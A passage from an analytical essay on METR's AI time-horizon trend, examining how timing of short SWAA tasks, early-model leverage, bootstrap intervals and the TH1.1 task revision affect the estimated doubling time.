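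A better explanation is that HCAST requires abilities that SWAA doesn't test. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by cause. In twelve the model kept repeating an action that had already failed, in eight it abandoned the task too early, and in four it planned badly or chose the wrong tool. Only six resulted from faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic, and the last run fitted none of these categories. So 24 of the 31 failures were of kinds that can hardly occur on a single-step question.

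GPT-2's and GPT-3's horizons therefore measure mainly what the models knew and whether they could make a simple choice. From GPT-4 onwards, the horizon also depends on whether a model can use tools and recover from its mistakes. Some of the growth between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may come from these abilities, which the earlier horizons barely measure.

### What happens when only the easy tasks have the wrong times

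Kwa and colleagues at METR tested their method on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug fixes from open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib. Annotators had already sorted the fixes into four bands by how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR assigned each fix the geometric mean of the two ends of its band. Fixes in the "under 15 minutes" band got 3.9 minutes, and those in the one-to-four-hour band got 120 minutes.

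They then timed baseliners on six of the fixes. Four from the shortest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean, 32.9 minutes, is more than eight times the assigned time. Two from the one-to-four-hour band averaged 131.6 minutes, only 10% above the assigned time.

The baseliners started without the few hours of preparation that the annotators had assumed. Getting to know an unfamiliar project can take half an hour even when the fix takes four minutes. An extra half hour makes much less difference to a two-hour job.

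The assigned times were therefore far too short for easy fixes and about right for longer ones. This lowers the horizons of weak models, which pass only easy fixes, and has little effect on strong ones. The horizons that Kwa and colleagues report show this pattern:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
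| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

Between GPT-4 and o1, released thirteen months apart, the horizon grew less than fivefold on METR's tasks but 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The fitted doubling time is around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. METR thinks the mistimed easy fixes partly explain the difference.

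They may not explain all of it, and four fixes are too few to work out a correction. METR measured 32.9 minutes for the shortest band, which is longer than the 30 minutes it assigned to the next band up without timing anyone, so the second band's times are probably wrong as well.

The same thing could happen on the long trend if SWAA's times are too short compared with HCAST's. The early models' horizons would then be too short, and growth since 2019 would look faster than it was. The difference in how the two sets of tasks were timed does suggest that SWAA's times are too short. If METR added ten seconds to every SWAA task for instructions, a three-second question would become a 13-second one, an increase of about two doublings, while a half-hour task would hardly change. But most of the 13 seconds would then have nothing to do with the question.

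### METR's own account of the limits

In a January 2026 METR note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa estimates that different conventions for timing people could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would increase estimated task lengths by about 25%. Counting a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that a task takes more than three hours would also increase them. Judging from the attempts above, this second change would affect HCAST far more than SWAA.

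Kwa writes that consistency mattered most. METR was consistent in how it averaged people's times, but not in whom it timed or when it started timing.

He also concedes that SWAA is lower in quality than some easy non-software tests, such as GSM8K. He doesn't think this matters for the trend, because the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. He argues that even timing errors that vary with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length.

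Kwa's argument is more convincing for small errors than for large ones. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. An error as large as the one METR found in SWE-bench Verified's shortest band would be three doublings, nearly a quarter of the range. There is no direct evidence that SWAA's times are off by that much, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

### Does difficulty rise evenly with human time?

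METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption in the October 2026 analysis that found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Their fuller version of the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

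Here α is an AI model's ability and θ is a task's difficulty. The curve f converts human time into difficulty. It can rise faster at some lengths than at others, but it can't fall. The two effects allow a task family or a single task to be harder or easier than is typical for its length. METR's formula makes f a straight line and omits the two effects. It also fits β separately for each AI model, while Nguyen and Fithian use one value for all of them.

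To test whether the extra flexibility helped, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They compared their predictions with those of a straight-line version that also used one β, which METR had found to predict better than its standard formula. The flexible curve was more accurate on all twelve measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

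Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. The reading overhead may contribute to it, because a 15-minute task with long instructions needn't involve more work than a five-minute task with short ones.

If the scale is uneven, the steady growth on METR's plot might come from the units. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by plotting the abilities α directly, without converting them to time. Ability has no natural unit, so they shifted and rescaled all the values together to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The result was almost identical to METR's plot, with an R² of 0.996. If the logs of the horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical gap between the two plots is about a fifth of a doubling, or 14%.

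The match is closer than the one between METR's horizons and those Nguyen and Fithian recalculated. They suggest that the flat stretch is too local to distort the ability estimates much, since every task in the suite helps determine them. METR's plot can then represent ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But they add that anyone who believes the curve really bends shouldn't call METR's figures time horizons.

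This also partly answers a commenter on the LessWrong forum essay *How to game the METR plot*, who found it a bit circular to assume that the log of task length is the natural scale for competence and then find competence rising steadily on that scale. The flexible curve could have taken any rising shape, and it came out close to straight over most of its range. But the new analysis still assumes the logistic formula, which determines what counts as an equal step in ability.

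The analysis is much less reassuring about the early models. The paper's text doesn't specify whether its 26 models include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If they do, the analysis uses their results on at most the original 170 tasks, because METR never ran these three on the newer tasks.

The sub-minute range also provides less information than you would expect from 66 tasks, since models from GPT-3.5 onwards pass almost all of them. When every model passes two tasks, the results can't show which is harder. The shape of the curve below a minute would therefore depend largely on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Nguyen and Fithian plot success rates over time only for lengths of 15 seconds or more, and both models' horizons are shorter than that. Their finding that difficulty is close to linear outside the flat stretch is much better supported for tasks of several hours than for tasks of several seconds.

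### Do one-step questions and projects belong on one axis?

Some critics reject human time as a measure of difficulty altogether. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis point out that the time needed to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, whereas the time needed to answer a question depends on the reasoning involved, the person's knowledge and much else. They think one could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and have GPT-4 score 50% on both. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that although Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard.

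The time a task takes humans is still a good predictor of success on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that it accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. Part of that fit comes from the contrast between short tasks that most models pass and long ones that most fail, so the figure doesn't show that the relation is smooth where the task suites meet.

Marcus and Davis have a stronger case about other collections of tasks. Kwa's note for METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software work. It also cites SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Price ought to roughly track the hours an engineer would need, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing. A horizon therefore describes performance on a particular kind of task,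 and it is debatable whether SWAA and HCAST tasks are the same kind.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that the seconds and hours parts of the scale are two benchmarks joined end to end. He suspects that the two suites differ in discrimination, meaning how much a score changes when ability changes, so joining them could distort the rate of growth. His objection is the most damaging for the early trend because it includes this mechanism.

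Suppose a long task is a chain of n small steps like those in SWAA, and every step has to succeed. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 95% to 98% adds only three points to the single-step score but raises success on a 20-step task from 36% to 67%. A single logistic curve is a compromise between the two suites. Lewis thinks steady progress could then appear to speed up once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

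Lewis finds support in an experiment by METR. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Lewis attributes the drop to the difference in discrimination, since perfect scores on the short tasks let the curve follow the steeper pattern on the long ones. METR's explanation is that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the tasks under 15 minutes include HCAST tasks as well as SWAA ones.

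Nguyen and Fithian's analysis doesn't settle the question either. Their curve lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time, but a given gain in α still changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, and Lewis's objection is that this amount may differ between tasks.

Viewing tasks as chains of steps also gives a reason to keep both suites on one axis. If the time a task takes a human is roughly proportional to its number of steps, a question and a project differ only in how many steps they contain, and a model's error rate on SWAA should predict its horizon on longer work. If each SWAA task is one five-second step that a model completes with probability p, its chance of finishing a chain falls to 50% after ln 0.5/ln p steps. For GPT-4, which scored 98% on SWAA, that is 34 steps, or just under three minutes. METR's two estimates of GPT-4's horizon, 3.5 and 5.4 minutes,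 are within a factor of two of this.

The agreement is encouraging but fragile. Raising the SWAA score from 97% to 99% would have raised the prediction from 1.9 minutes to 5.7, and a single one of the 66 tasks is worth about 1.5 percentage points.

Real tasks also don't behave quite like chains of equally risky steps. If they did, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be a quarter to a sixth. Repeated attempts at the same task also have the same outcome too often. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks if each attempt were an independent draw at the success rate the straight-line fit predicts. The actual figure is 83%, so a model's success depends heavily on which task it gets, even among tasks that take people equally long.

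## How much do three early models decide the doubling time?

Lucky guesses may make GPT-2's horizon too long, and METR's way of timing people on the short tasks may make all three early horizons too short. How much these errors change the doubling time depends on where the three models are along the trend line.

METR publishes its raw data, and *AI Doubling Rate* lists each model's release date and horizon, so anyone can check this. A least-squares line through the twelve record-setting models from GPT-2 to o3 gives a doubling time of 207 days, the same as Kwa and colleagues report. (The list puts o3 at 1.6 hours instead of 110 minutes, which changes the result by one day.) The recalculated figures below come from this refit, not from METR.

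### How one point moves the line

The slope of a least-squares line is

b = Σ(x − x̄)y / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is a model's release date in days, x̄ is the average release date, and y is log₂ of the horizon. Each y counts in proportion to its distance from the average date. If the horizon of model i changes by δ doublings, the slope therefore changes by

Δb = (xᵢ − x̄)δ / Σ(x − x̄)²

Changing a model's time horizon tilts the trend line more the further the model's release date is from the average. Near the average date, the change shifts the whole line up or down and hardly tilts it.

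The average release date of the twelve models is mid-July 2023. This is late in a series that starts in February 2019, because seven of the twelve came out between May 2024 and April 2025. GPT-2 came out 1,614 days before the average date, and o3 only 639 days after it. The formula squares these distances, so GPT-2 alone accounts for 45% of the sum Σ(x − x̄)², and the three early models together account for 72%.

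A point's leverage is 1/n plus its share of that sum, where n is the number of points. GPT-2's leverage is 0.53, so raising its horizon by one doubling raises the fitted line at GPT-2's date by 0.53 doublings. GPT-4, released four months before the average date, has a leverage of 0.09.

Adding newer models hasn't reduced this influence. By November 2025, five more models had set records, ending with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Refitting the trend to all seventeen models gives a doubling time of 196 days, which matches the figure METR published for its original suite. The three early models still account for 73% of the squared spread. Each new model also moves the average date later, and so further from GPT-2.

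### An error in one horizon

Suppose that GPT-2's true horizon is a third of METR's estimate, or 0.8 seconds. That is roughly the largest correction for guessing. A third is 1.58 doublings down, so δ is −1.58, and Σ(x − x̄)² is about 5.79 million:

Δb = (−1,614 × −1.58) / 5,793,000 = 0.00044 doublings per day

The slope rises from 0.00482 to 0.00526 doublings per day, and the doubling time falls from 207 days to 190. A threefold error in the most influential point therefore changes the doubling time by less than a tenth. The effect is small because a threefold error is only 1.58 doublings, while the fitted line rises by almost eleven doublings between GPT-2 and o3, and because the other eleven points limit how much the slope can change.

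The table shows what happens to the doubling time when a horizon is four times shorter or four times longer than METR's estimate.

| Horizon changed | Days from average date | Share of squared spread | Four times shorter | Four times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −1,614 | 45% | 186 days | 234 days |
| GPT-3 | −1,145 | 23% | 192 days | 226 days |
| GPT-3.5 | −489 | 4% | 200 days | 215 days |
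| GPT-4 | −125 | 0.3% | 206 days | 209 days |
| o3 | +639 | 7% | 217 days | 198 days |
| All three early models | – | 72% | 168 days | 270 days |

GPT-3.5's horizon is the hardest of the three to estimate, but it affects the doubling time the least. In the simplified example, its horizon is 13 seconds with the Cauchy curve and 150 seconds with the Weibull curve, which would give doubling times of 202 and 215 days, respectively.

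The refit supports Thomas Kwa's point, in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), that an error of this size in GPT-2's horizon alone hardly matters. Setting that horizon to half a second gives a doubling time of 183 days, and setting it to three seconds gives 211 days, both well inside METR's interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time would reach 240 days only if GPT-2's horizon were about 12 seconds, which is longer than METR's estimate for GPT-3.

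### An error that all three share

When several horizons are wrong, the effects of those errors on the slope add up. If all twelve were wrong by the same factor, the effects would cancel exactly, because the models' signed distances from the average date sum to zero. The line would move up or down without tilting. A mistake in the whole time scale, such as timing people who are all twice as slow as they should be, would therefore leave the slope unchanged.

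An error that affects only the early models changes the doubling time. Making all three horizons four times longer raises it from 207 days to 270, and making them four times shorter lowers it to 168. If the three true horizons are 2.2 times longer than METR's estimates, the doubling time reaches 240 days, the upper end of METR's interval.

Wrong human times on the SWAA tasks would cause almost exactly this kind of error. If people really needed four times as long for every SWAA task, the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 would rise about fourfold, since they rest almost entirely on those tasks. GPT-3.5's horizon lies between the SWAA and HCAST results, and would rise a little over twofold according to the simplified calculation that joins the two. The doubling time would then be about 266 days. An error of more than eightfold, like the one Kwa and colleagues found in the shortest SWE-bench Verified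 fixes, would raise the doubling time from seven months to more than 300 days, or ten months or more. Nobody has shown that SWAA's times are wrong by anything like that much.

Such a mistake wouldn't be visible in the plot. In the refit, which has a doubling time of 207 days, the models typically lie 0.57 doublings from the line. If all three early horizons were four times longer, the doubling time would be 270 days and the typical distance would be 0.56 doublings. Kwa and colleagues cite an R² of at least 0.96 for their exponential fit, and the altered data would still reach 0.96. So a close fit isn't evidence that the short tasks are on the same scale as the long ones.

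An error in the other direction would be easier to notice. Making the early horizons four times shorter increases the typical distance from the line to 0.82 doublings, mostly because it creates a large jump between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### What the early models add

The distance that gives the early models their influence also makes them valuable. The standard error of a least-squares slope, which measures its uncertainty from scatter around the line, is

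SE(b) = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where s is the typical distance of the points from the line. Dropping the three early models reduces the squared spread in dates from 5.79 million to 0.47 million, a factor of about twelve. Part of the loss comes from the shares in the table, and the rest comes from the average date moving a year later, to July 2024, which brings it closer to the nine models that remain. If the scatter stays the same, the standard error grows by √12.4, or about 3.5 times.

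With s at 0.57 doublings, two standard errors either side of the 207-day slope give a range of 189 to 230 days when the early models are included. If the nine later models alone gave the same slope, the range would be 154 to 316 days. The shorter series would also be more sensitive to a single bad estimate. GPT-4 would be its earliest model, and a threefold error in GPT-4's horizon would change the slope almost four times as much as a threefold error in GPT-2's horizon does in the full series.

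Including the early models therefore reduces the effect of random scatter but adds any timing error that the short tasks share. On the same assumptions, and if growth was steady throughout, the full series gives a slope with a smaller typical error than the nine later models alone, as long as the shared error is less than about 2.7-fold. METR's choice to include the early models is reasonable for modest timing errors, including a twofold one, but a fourfold error would outweigh the benefit of the extra years of data.

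### What METR's interval covers

The interval of 166 to 240 days comes from METR's bootstrap over families, tasks and runs, not from the standard error above. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis on the LessWrong forum, points out that the trend line treats every horizon as an exact measurement. Only the bootstrap accounts for how uncertainty about the horizons affects the slope. METR also recalculates the family weights for each bootstrap sample.

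Redrawing the tasks accounts for the luck involved in choosing them, which can be considerable. The LessWrong reanalysis estimates, from the TH1.1 data, that a task one standard deviation harder than is typical for its length is as hard for models as a typical task 4.7 times longer. A suite that happened to include more of these harder tasks would give shorter horizons. METR says its intervals show how likely it would be to get the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks.

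An easy draw of tasks needn't raise every model's horizon, because the early and later models' horizons depend on different tasks. A draw of easy SWAA tasks raises the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 but not that of o3, which flattens the trend line. The bootstrap includes this effect, so it covers one kind of error that the early models share.

However, the bootstrap has only five SWAA families to redraw, compared with 46 from HCAST. Each SWAA family is missing from about a third of the redrawn suites. Redrawing can repeat or omit these families, but it can't add kinds of small steps that METR never wrote tasks for, such as reading an error message. With so few families, a bootstrap also tends to give intervals that are too narrow. For a simple average over five families, it understates the standard error by about a tenth.

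The interval doesn't account for timing errors, because a task rated at three seconds keeps that rating in every redraw. METR confirms that its model doesn't include noise in the task lengths. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of such noise separately by multiplying each human time by its own random factor, drawn from the variation they saw among baseliners. According to METR, this made minimal difference to the results.

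That check addresses independent errors, which mostly average out. If each of the 66 SWAA times were off by a typical factor of two, some too long and others too short, the average error would be about 9%, which would move the doubling time by three days. If all 66 were too short by a factor of two, the errors would not average out, and the doubling time would be about 30 days too short.

All 10,000 redraws also use the same fitting method, so any error in the method affects every one of them. METR found that the penalty on steep success curves that it used until March 2026 tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which makes growth look faster. The effect on the long trend was probably small, since Kwa and colleagues had varied the strength of the penalty and found that the slope barely changed.

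The interval also treats the twelve models as fixed. Leaving out one early model at a time gives doubling times of 196 days without GPT-2, 206 without GPT-3 and 212 without GPT-3.5, so the result doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. Redrawing the models as well, which Kwa and colleagues did only for their forecasts, would vary the mix of early models more. When twelve models are drawn at random from the twelve, with repeats allowed, 35% of draws omit GPT-2 and 3% omit all three early models.

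Resampling the twelve existing models can't show how the trend would have looked if different models had been released. All three early models came from OpenAI, and the series has none between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-3.5 in March 2022. If another company had released a stronger model in 2021, it would have set a record and changed the early part of the line.

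## Does the doubling time hold when the short tasks are dropped?

The simplest way to test whether the SWAA tasks distort the doubling time is to fit the trend again without them. But GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have no measurable horizon without SWAA, so the new trend has to start with GPT-4, in March 2023, and loses the first four years. If the doubling time changes, the SWAA tasks may have distorted the original estimate, or growth since 2023 may differ from earlier growth.

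### METR's check without SWAA

Kwa and colleagues tested this using only HCAST and RE-Bench, with eleven models from GPT-4 to o3. The horizon doubled every 172 days, compared with 207 days for the full series, so it grew about 4.4-fold per year instead of 3.4-fold.

The reported difference is within the margin of error, but that margin is wide. In his note on limitations for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calls the error bars without SWAA "super wide". Even with SWAA, and with models up to November 2025, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 129 to 211 days. A test this imprecise could easily miss a real difference of a month between the two doubling times.

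The result is still evidence against SWAA's human times being too short, if we assume that growth was steady and both series should therefore give the same doubling time. If those times were four times too short, correcting them would lengthen the full-series doubling time to about 266 days, much further from the other series' 172 days. Correcting for GPT-2's lucky guesses would shorten the full-series doubling time and bring the two closer together.

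Kwa and colleagues call the comparison a retrodiction because it uses a line fitted to the later years to estimate horizons for the earlier ones. The table extends two such lines back to the early models. The 191-day line comes from the first version of the paper, which didn't yet include o3. METR doesn't publish these estimates, so those in the table are based on the assumption that each line passes through the average point of the record-setting models from GPT-4 onwards.

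| Model | METR's estimate with SWAA | Implied by the 191-day line | Implied by the 172-day line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.4 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 8.9 seconds | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 56 seconds | 42 seconds |

These are good predictions for lines fitted to two years of data with no task shorter than a minute. The 172-day line comes within about 20% of GPT-3.5's horizon but misses GPT-2's by a factor of five. Lucky guesses by GPT-2 may explain part of that error, since a rough correction for them lowers its horizon to 1–1.5 seconds.

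### Why the gap widened between versions of the paper

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the doubling time was 212 days for the full series and 191 days without SWAA. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the two growth rates agreed to within 11% and that extending the recent trend backward matched the longer one well. In the later version, published at NeurIPS, the figures are 207 and 172 days, which makes growth since 2023 about 20% faster than growth over the full series. There, Kwa and colleagues write that the recent trend "may be faster".

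The main change was the addition of o3, whose horizon lies above the trend line. The refitted doubling times in this section are recalculated from METR's published TH1 horizons and are not METR's own results. Adding o3 to the eleven earlier record-setting models shortens the full-series doubling time by about five days, which matches METR's revision from 212 to 207 days. Adding it to only the eight from GPT-4 onward shortens the doubling time by about 22 days. METR's figure without SWAA fell by a similar amount, 19 days.

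One model can have this effect because the shorter series has few other points to constrain the fitted line. Among the nine models from GPT-4 onwards, o3 accounts for 17% of the squared spread in release dates, compared with 7% in the full series. The original agreement to within 11% therefore depended partly on when METR stopped collecting data, since adding o3, released in April 2025, nearly doubled the gap.

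### Separating the tasks from the years

METR doesn't report a fit of the same post-2023 models with and without the SWAA tasks, which would show how those tasks affect the trend. The nearest figure it gives is a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, with SWAA included. This is close to 172 days, but the difference between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of SWAA, because the 165-day trend runs to November 2025 and the 172-day trend stops at o3.

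METR's published horizons allow a closer match. In the refit, the nine record-setting models from GPT-4 to o3 give a doubling time of about 190 days with SWAA included. Extending the fit to Claude Opus 4.5 gives 165 days, the same as METR's figure.

| Models in the trend | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve record-setters, GPT-2 to o3 | All | 207 days |
| Nine record-setters, GPT-4 to o3 | All | 190 days |
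| The same nine and Claude 3 Opus | All | 181 days |
| METR's eleven models, GPT-4 to o3 | HCAST and RE-Bench | 172 days |
| Fourteen record-setters, GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | All | 165 days |

Changing the period alone shortens the doubling time from 207 days to 190, nearly half of the total difference. Dropping SWAA could account for at most the remaining 18 days, and probably less, because the last step also changes which models are included. METR's eleven models include near-frontier ones that never set a record. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, is probably one of them. METR measured its time horizon at 6.4 minutes, well below the trend at that date, so including it makes the line steeper.

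The refit also uses METR's later listing of o3, at 94 minutes. Using Kwa and colleagues' figure of 110 minutes instead, and including Claude 3 Opus, gives a doubling time of 177 days. That leaves a gap of only five days to attribute to SWAA and the other difference in models, which suggests that the choice of years and models matters more than whether the short tasks are included.

SWAA can still affect the horizons of later models, especially the weaker ones. GPT-4 passed 98% of SWAA and 23% of HCAST, so without SWAA its success curve would include few tasks that the model passes reliably. o3 passed 65% of HCAST, so its curve has plenty of successes with or without SWAA. If removing SWAA lowered the horizons of both 2023 versions of GPT-4 by just over a fifth, that alone would shorten the doubling time from 190 days to 172.

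Human time also still predicts success when SWAA is removed, but less well. A reader who reran METR's public code without the short tasks found that average success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, close to the 7.2 points on the full suite. However, human time explained only about half of the variation in success rates, down from 83%.

### What happened when METR changed the longer tasks

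Without SWAA, the trend depends on a small number of longer tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite take humans between one and four hours, the range in which frontier horizons grew during 2025. The January 2026 revision of the suite shows how much the choice of longer tasks matters.

METR kept all 66 SWAA tasks in TH1.1 but changed much of the rest of the suite. Of the 162 longer tasks, 73 are new, and METR revised the definition or the human time of 53 that it kept. It then measured 14 models again. The table compares the doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

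| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full series from 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (stitched) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1. The 20% figure roughly matches the fall in the doubling time, from 165 days to 131. The number of doublings per year rises by 26%.

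For the full-series figure under TH1.1, METR combined the TH1 horizons of the three early models, which it didn't retest, with the TH1.1 horizons of later models. The combined trend has almost exactly the same doubling time as the old one, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

Among later models, the horizon fell by 35% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and by 57% for the November 2023 version. Most recent models' horizons rose, with increases of 29% for o3, 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. These changes make the post-2023 trend line steeper because they lower its start and raise its end.

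The long-run doubling time hardly changed because the revisions mostly shifted growth from one part of the series to the other. The table shows the number of doublings before and after GPT-4's release.

| | TH1 | Stitched trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.1 doublings | 6.5 doublings |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7 doublings | 6.5 doublings |
| Total | 12.8 doublings | 13.0 doublings |

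GPT-2's horizon stayed at 2.4 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%, so total growth over the nearly seven years between them is almost unchanged. GPT-4 was released between the two, in March 2023, so lowering its horizon reduces the growth before that date and increases the growth after it by the same factor.

The refit gives the same result for the fitted lines. METR lists new horizons for six of the 17 record-setting models in TH1. Replacing only those six horizons gives the following doubling times.

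| | TH1 | Two GPT-4 versions revised | All six models revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full series | 196 days | 194 days | 191 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 145 days | 140 days |

The two GPT-4 revisions account for most of the faster growth since 2023. They barely affect the full series, because both models came out fairly near its average date and the early models have a lot of leverage. The remaining differences from METR's figures presumably come from models that METR didn't list or didn't measure again. TH1.1 has 11 state-of-the-art models, compared with 17 in TH1.

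So the much faster recent rate comes more from lower scores for two old models than from higher scores for new ones. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the old ones. METR also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria platform to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 minutes in Inspect. But the switch can't explain the 35% fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the model.

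METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes the results to expect from an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 shares more than half of its longer tasks with TH1. The two results should therefore be closer together than the interval suggests, so a new result within it offers only limited reassurance.

### Whether stitching matters

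A stitched trend assumes that the three early models would have the same horizons on the new suite. This is safe for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because all the new tasks are HCAST tasks that both would almost certainly fail.

GPT-3.5's horizon depends on HCAST as well as SWAA. If the new tasks lowered it as much as they lowered GPT-4's, it would fall by 35–57%, to 16–24 seconds. The full-series doubling time would then shorten from 196 days to 192–194, so measuring GPT-3.5 again would make little difference to the long-run rate.

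More seriously, the early points no longer agree with the later trend. Extending the 131-day line back to February 2019 implies a horizon for GPT-2 of about 0.03 seconds, some 70 times shorter than METR's estimate. No plausible correction for guessing is that large. Either growth quickened after 2023, or the early horizons aren't on the same scale as the later ones. The stitched doubling time of 196 days combines two different rates, and its agreement with the old figure doesn't independently confirm either.

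METR published these figures before its March 2026 correction to the success-curve fit. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which by itself would slow the trend. METR has since added more models to the series. Poleg's chart of METR's results file, with data up to April 2026, still shows a faster trend since 2023, with a doubling time of about 129 days, compared with about 188 days for the whole period.

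### A reanalysis using only private tasks

The reanalysis by abstractapplic, who had written a task for HCAST, also dropped SWAA, but did so because models may have seen published tasks or their solutions during training. This would inflate the scores of newer models most. Keeping only the fully private HCAST tasks left 32 of the original 170 tasks and none of the three early models.

Using the full data, abstractapplic projected, as METR had, that AI would complete month-long tasks before 2030. Using only the private tasks moved the projected date to mid-2039. That date implies a doubling time of roughly a year and a half if the trend line starts near Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour. Fitting only the models from GPT-4o onwards gave a date of mid-2032.

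Taken at face value, this would mean that METR's trend depended on tasks that models had already seen. But two of the paper's authors replied that the filter had mostly removed the information needed to measure a trend. Megan Kinniment pointed out that it selectively removed the easiest tasks, since every task under a minute belongs to SWAA. Thomas Kwa estimated the damage in two steps:

- Using 32 tasks instead of 170 widens the error bars by about √(170/32), or 2.3 times.
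- Losing the models before GPT-4 cuts the range of release dates to a third, which widens the error bars on the slope by another three times.

Together, these factors make the error bars about 6.9 times wider. In the refit, dropping the three early models increases the standard error 3.5-fold, which is close to Kwa's second factor.

Kwa also reran METR's analysis without SWAA and RE-Bench. The program stopped with an error because in some resamples the models did better on longer tasks than on shorter ones. When he suppressed the errors and fitted the 2024–2025 trend, the 80% interval for the arrival of AI with a one-month time horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. That interval includes both the 2039 date and METR's forecast of around 2030.

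METR had seen the same problem before it wrote SWAA. Kinniment described a very early plot that used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of one another. Extending that trend by twelve months gave a 95% interval of 30 minutes to two years for the horizon.

METR wrote the SWAA tasks in-house and has kept nearly all of them unpublished, so they count as private here. When Kwa combined them with the private HCAST tasks, the doubling time was roughly eight months, a little longer than METR's seven. abstractapplic then restored SWAA and the three early models and corrected the post, changing its dates to mid-2030 for the full trend and mid-2029 for models from GPT-4o onwards.

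The nine-year difference between mid-2039 and mid-2030 therefore comes mostly from removing SWAA, not from removing public tasks. But restoring SWAA doesn't prove that the private HCAST tasks alone support a seven- or eight-month doubling time. Kwa says there are so few of them that it is hard to tell whether, among tasks under an hour, longer ones are harder than shorter ones. The early models supply most of the information about the slope, so the combined result largely reflects SWAA.

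METR's later check is a better test of whether public tasks inflate the horizons. In March 2026, METR recalculated the TH1.1 horizons without any task whose problem and solution are public. This removed 28 of 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks but only one SWAA task, so nearly all of the shortest tasks remained. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, and some went up. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because it had done unusually well on RE-Bench. METR thought those scores were legitimate, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

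## Does it hold when the short tasks are reweighted or replaced?

Two tests are less drastic than dropping SWAA because they keep the three early models in the trend. One changes the weight of the SWAA tasks in the fit, and the other replaces them with different tasks that take seconds.

### How much SWAA counts

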